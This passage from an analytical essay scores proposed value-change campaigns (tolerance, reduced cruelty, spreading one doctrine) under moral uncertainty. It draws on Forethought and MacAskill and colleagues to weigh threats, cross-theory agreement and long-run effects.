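How much harm threats would do depends on the structure of the correct moral theory. If there is an upper limit to how good the world can be, good things can offset bad ones, and bad things don't count for much more, then Forethought thinks trade would probably lead to a mostly great future even if people carried out some threats. If bad things count for much more, or if goods and bads are added up separately, it thinks such a future is unlikely. On theories with no upper limit, the result is uncertain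 even when bad things count for no more than good ones. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. It isn't sure that groups would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that the system would last.

The foundation's score of 15 for tolerance on the suffering-focused view assumes that threats stay under control. If the score would be −200 when they don't, tolerance becomes worse than no intervention on that view once the chance of losing control exceeds 15/215, or about 7%. The staff would have little basis for judging whether the chance is above 7%. A campaign to promote bargaining would be safer if it also taught people to condemn extortion.

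People with absolute principles may object to a deal even if nobody makes threats. Someone who thinks factory farming violates animals' rights may refuse to let it continue in exchange for money, just as an abolitionist might have refused to tolerate slavery in return for some other reform. On a suffering-focused view, leaving distant galaxies to others is acceptable only if the deal limits the suffering they create there.

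Tolerance ranks second when every theory's scores are given the same range, and also under the Borda rule. It does well under methods that reward a good score on every theory, but it gets no money under the marketplace method because no theory's representative would choose it first. A funder that divides its budget this way could therefore spend nothing on the trade between people that tolerance supports.

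### Reduced cruelty

MacAskill and colleagues identify several moral claims that some plausible theories support and almost none oppose. One is that relieving suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Some theories imply this and others treat the two as equally important, but MacAskill and colleagues think no reasonable theory treats relief as less important. Under moral uncertainty, it therefore makes sense to give relieving suffering somewhat more weight than a classical utilitarian would. They also think no plausible theory gives people a reason to harm others for its own sake.

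A campaign against cruelty seems to benefit from both claims. It also reduces the risk of extremely bad outcomes. Anthis and Paez imagine a choice about whether to create a new world, with a 99% chance that everyone in it has a wonderful life and a 1% chance that everyone lives in extreme torment. If a tormented life is more than 99 times as bad as a wonderful life is good, it would be wrong to create the world. Even someone who thinks torment is less bad than that may have some credence in a theory on which it is worse.

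Retributivists are an exception to the claim about harm, because they think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Ruiz says people have sometimes treated destroying enemy soldiers and plagues of insects as positively good. He also counts a move from purely retributive justice towards restorative justice as a possible improvement in moral concepts. A retributivist could support a campaign against torturing the innocent but oppose one against harsh punishment.

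Whether moral theories agree on avoiding meat may depend on the animal. MacAskill and colleagues quote a philosopher who wrote that no view seems to forbid avoiding meat. They reply that some farm animals, such as cows and sheep, seem to have moderately happy lives, and that buying their meat causes more of them to exist, so avoiding it may be wrong under total utilitarianism. The argument doesn't apply to animals whose lives are so bad that they would be better off never existing, as most people would say of factory-farmed chickens.

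Avoiding harm can also use up money that would do more good elsewhere. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that if a strict vegetarian diet cost an extra $1.53 a week for forty years, the total would be enough to save a life in a poor country. Someone who thinks people have strong duties to the poor therefore can't treat vegetarianism as free of moral risk, though this doesn't show that it is wrong.

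A campaign aimed at the worst and least useful forms of cruelty would avoid most of these objections but give up some of its possible benefits. In the foundation's table, reduced cruelty is better than no intervention under every theory, and it ranks third both with equal ranges and under the Borda rule. It ranks fifth with points counted equally, because its gain on the total utilitarian view is small.

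It might also affect threats in two opposite ways. People who hate cruelty should be less willing to carry out a threat to cause suffering, but people who care intensely about suffering have more to lose when others threaten to cause it.

### Spreading one doctrine

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness favors the doctrine campaign when points count equally across theories, and so does the marketplace. But the campaign is objectionable under two of the foundation's three theories, and the loss on the suffering-focused view is large.

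Even a convinced total utilitarian should question the 100 points. Forethought argues that accepting classical utilitarianism would be nowhere near enough for two people to agree on what a mostly great future looks like. They would also have to agree on what wellbeing is, which physical systems produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. A campaign could win millions of converts while leaving those questions open, or spread its organisers' bad guesses about the answers. If the converts had only a one in four chance of getting the details right, and the campaign did no good otherwise, the score would fall to 25 and the average to −6.5.

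MacAskill and colleagues point out that every past generation committed great wrongs on the basis of false moral views, and think it would be extremely surprising if the present one were the first to have even broadly the right outlook. This is another reason not to entrench any current doctrine, including human-centred and suffering-focused ones. It counts less against a campaign that people can easily reverse, because they could correct the mistake.

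### How much agreement is worth

Three of the foundation's proposals (reflection, tolerance and reduced cruelty) do better than doing nothing on every theory considered, but the staff chose only three theories. Suppose each plausible theory had an independent 90% chance of favouring a given value change. The chance that all of them favoured it would be 73% for three theories but only 12% for 20. Agreement among three is therefore modest evidence that a longer list would agree. Unanimity across a long list is too strict a test, since someone can nearly always think of a theory that counts against the change. It makes more sense to ask how much credence the opposing theories have and how much is at stake according to them.

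Theories can also agree because the staff made the same mistake in every column. The foundation used one forecast of what reflection would do, and if that forecast is wrong, all three scores are wrong. Asking other forecasters might help, but adding more theories wouldn't.

A vague description can create agreement that disappears once the details are clear. Ruiz makes a related point about the expanding circle. If the phrase means extending moral standing to more beings, it leaves out many kinds of moral progress, such as better institutions and better ways of reflecting. If it covers those too, it just means moral progress, which nearly everyone favours, and that agreement doesn't help a funder choose a programme. A proposal is worth scoring only if it states whose values it would change, in what direction and by what means.

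Some proposals are uncontroversial because they achieve very little. A reflection programme a tenth the size of the original would score 3, 1 and 0.6, which is better than nothing on every theory. But a funder who chose it over wider concern would give up an average of 9.6 points to avoid a loss of 2 on the human-centred view. The full programme is a safer choice than the doctrine, but choosing it gives up 70 points if total utilitarianism is true.

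Agreement may not last, either. Forethought notes that people with very different outlooks now support health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any goal. Once technology gives everyone plenty of them, people will turn to what they value for its own sake. A life designed for the greatest pleasure might then look very different from one designed to satisfy preferences. So a campaign that all three theories favour this decade could help shape a future they sharply disagree about.

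Nobody can be confident whether some changes are good or bad overall. One example is the shift to smaller families, which many people consider part of social progress. Forethought points out that if the US birth rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian might see the missing lives as an enormous loss, but other effects, good or bad, could matter more.

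The same problem affects even reduced cruelty. Suppose its 3 points on the human-centred view cover only the next few decades, and its later effects could be worth either 1,000 points, if the campaign makes future societies gentler, or −1,000, if it makes them easier for ruthless groups to extort. At even odds, these later effects cancel out. But if the chance of the bad result is above 50.15%, the campaign does more harm than good in expectation. No forecaster can estimate the effects of a value change centuries from now that precisely.

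The staff could rank the proposals on their near-term effects alone and say so. They could defend these scores with evidence. But the ranking would leave out most of what matters on the total utilitarian view, so it wouldn't be neutral between the theories.
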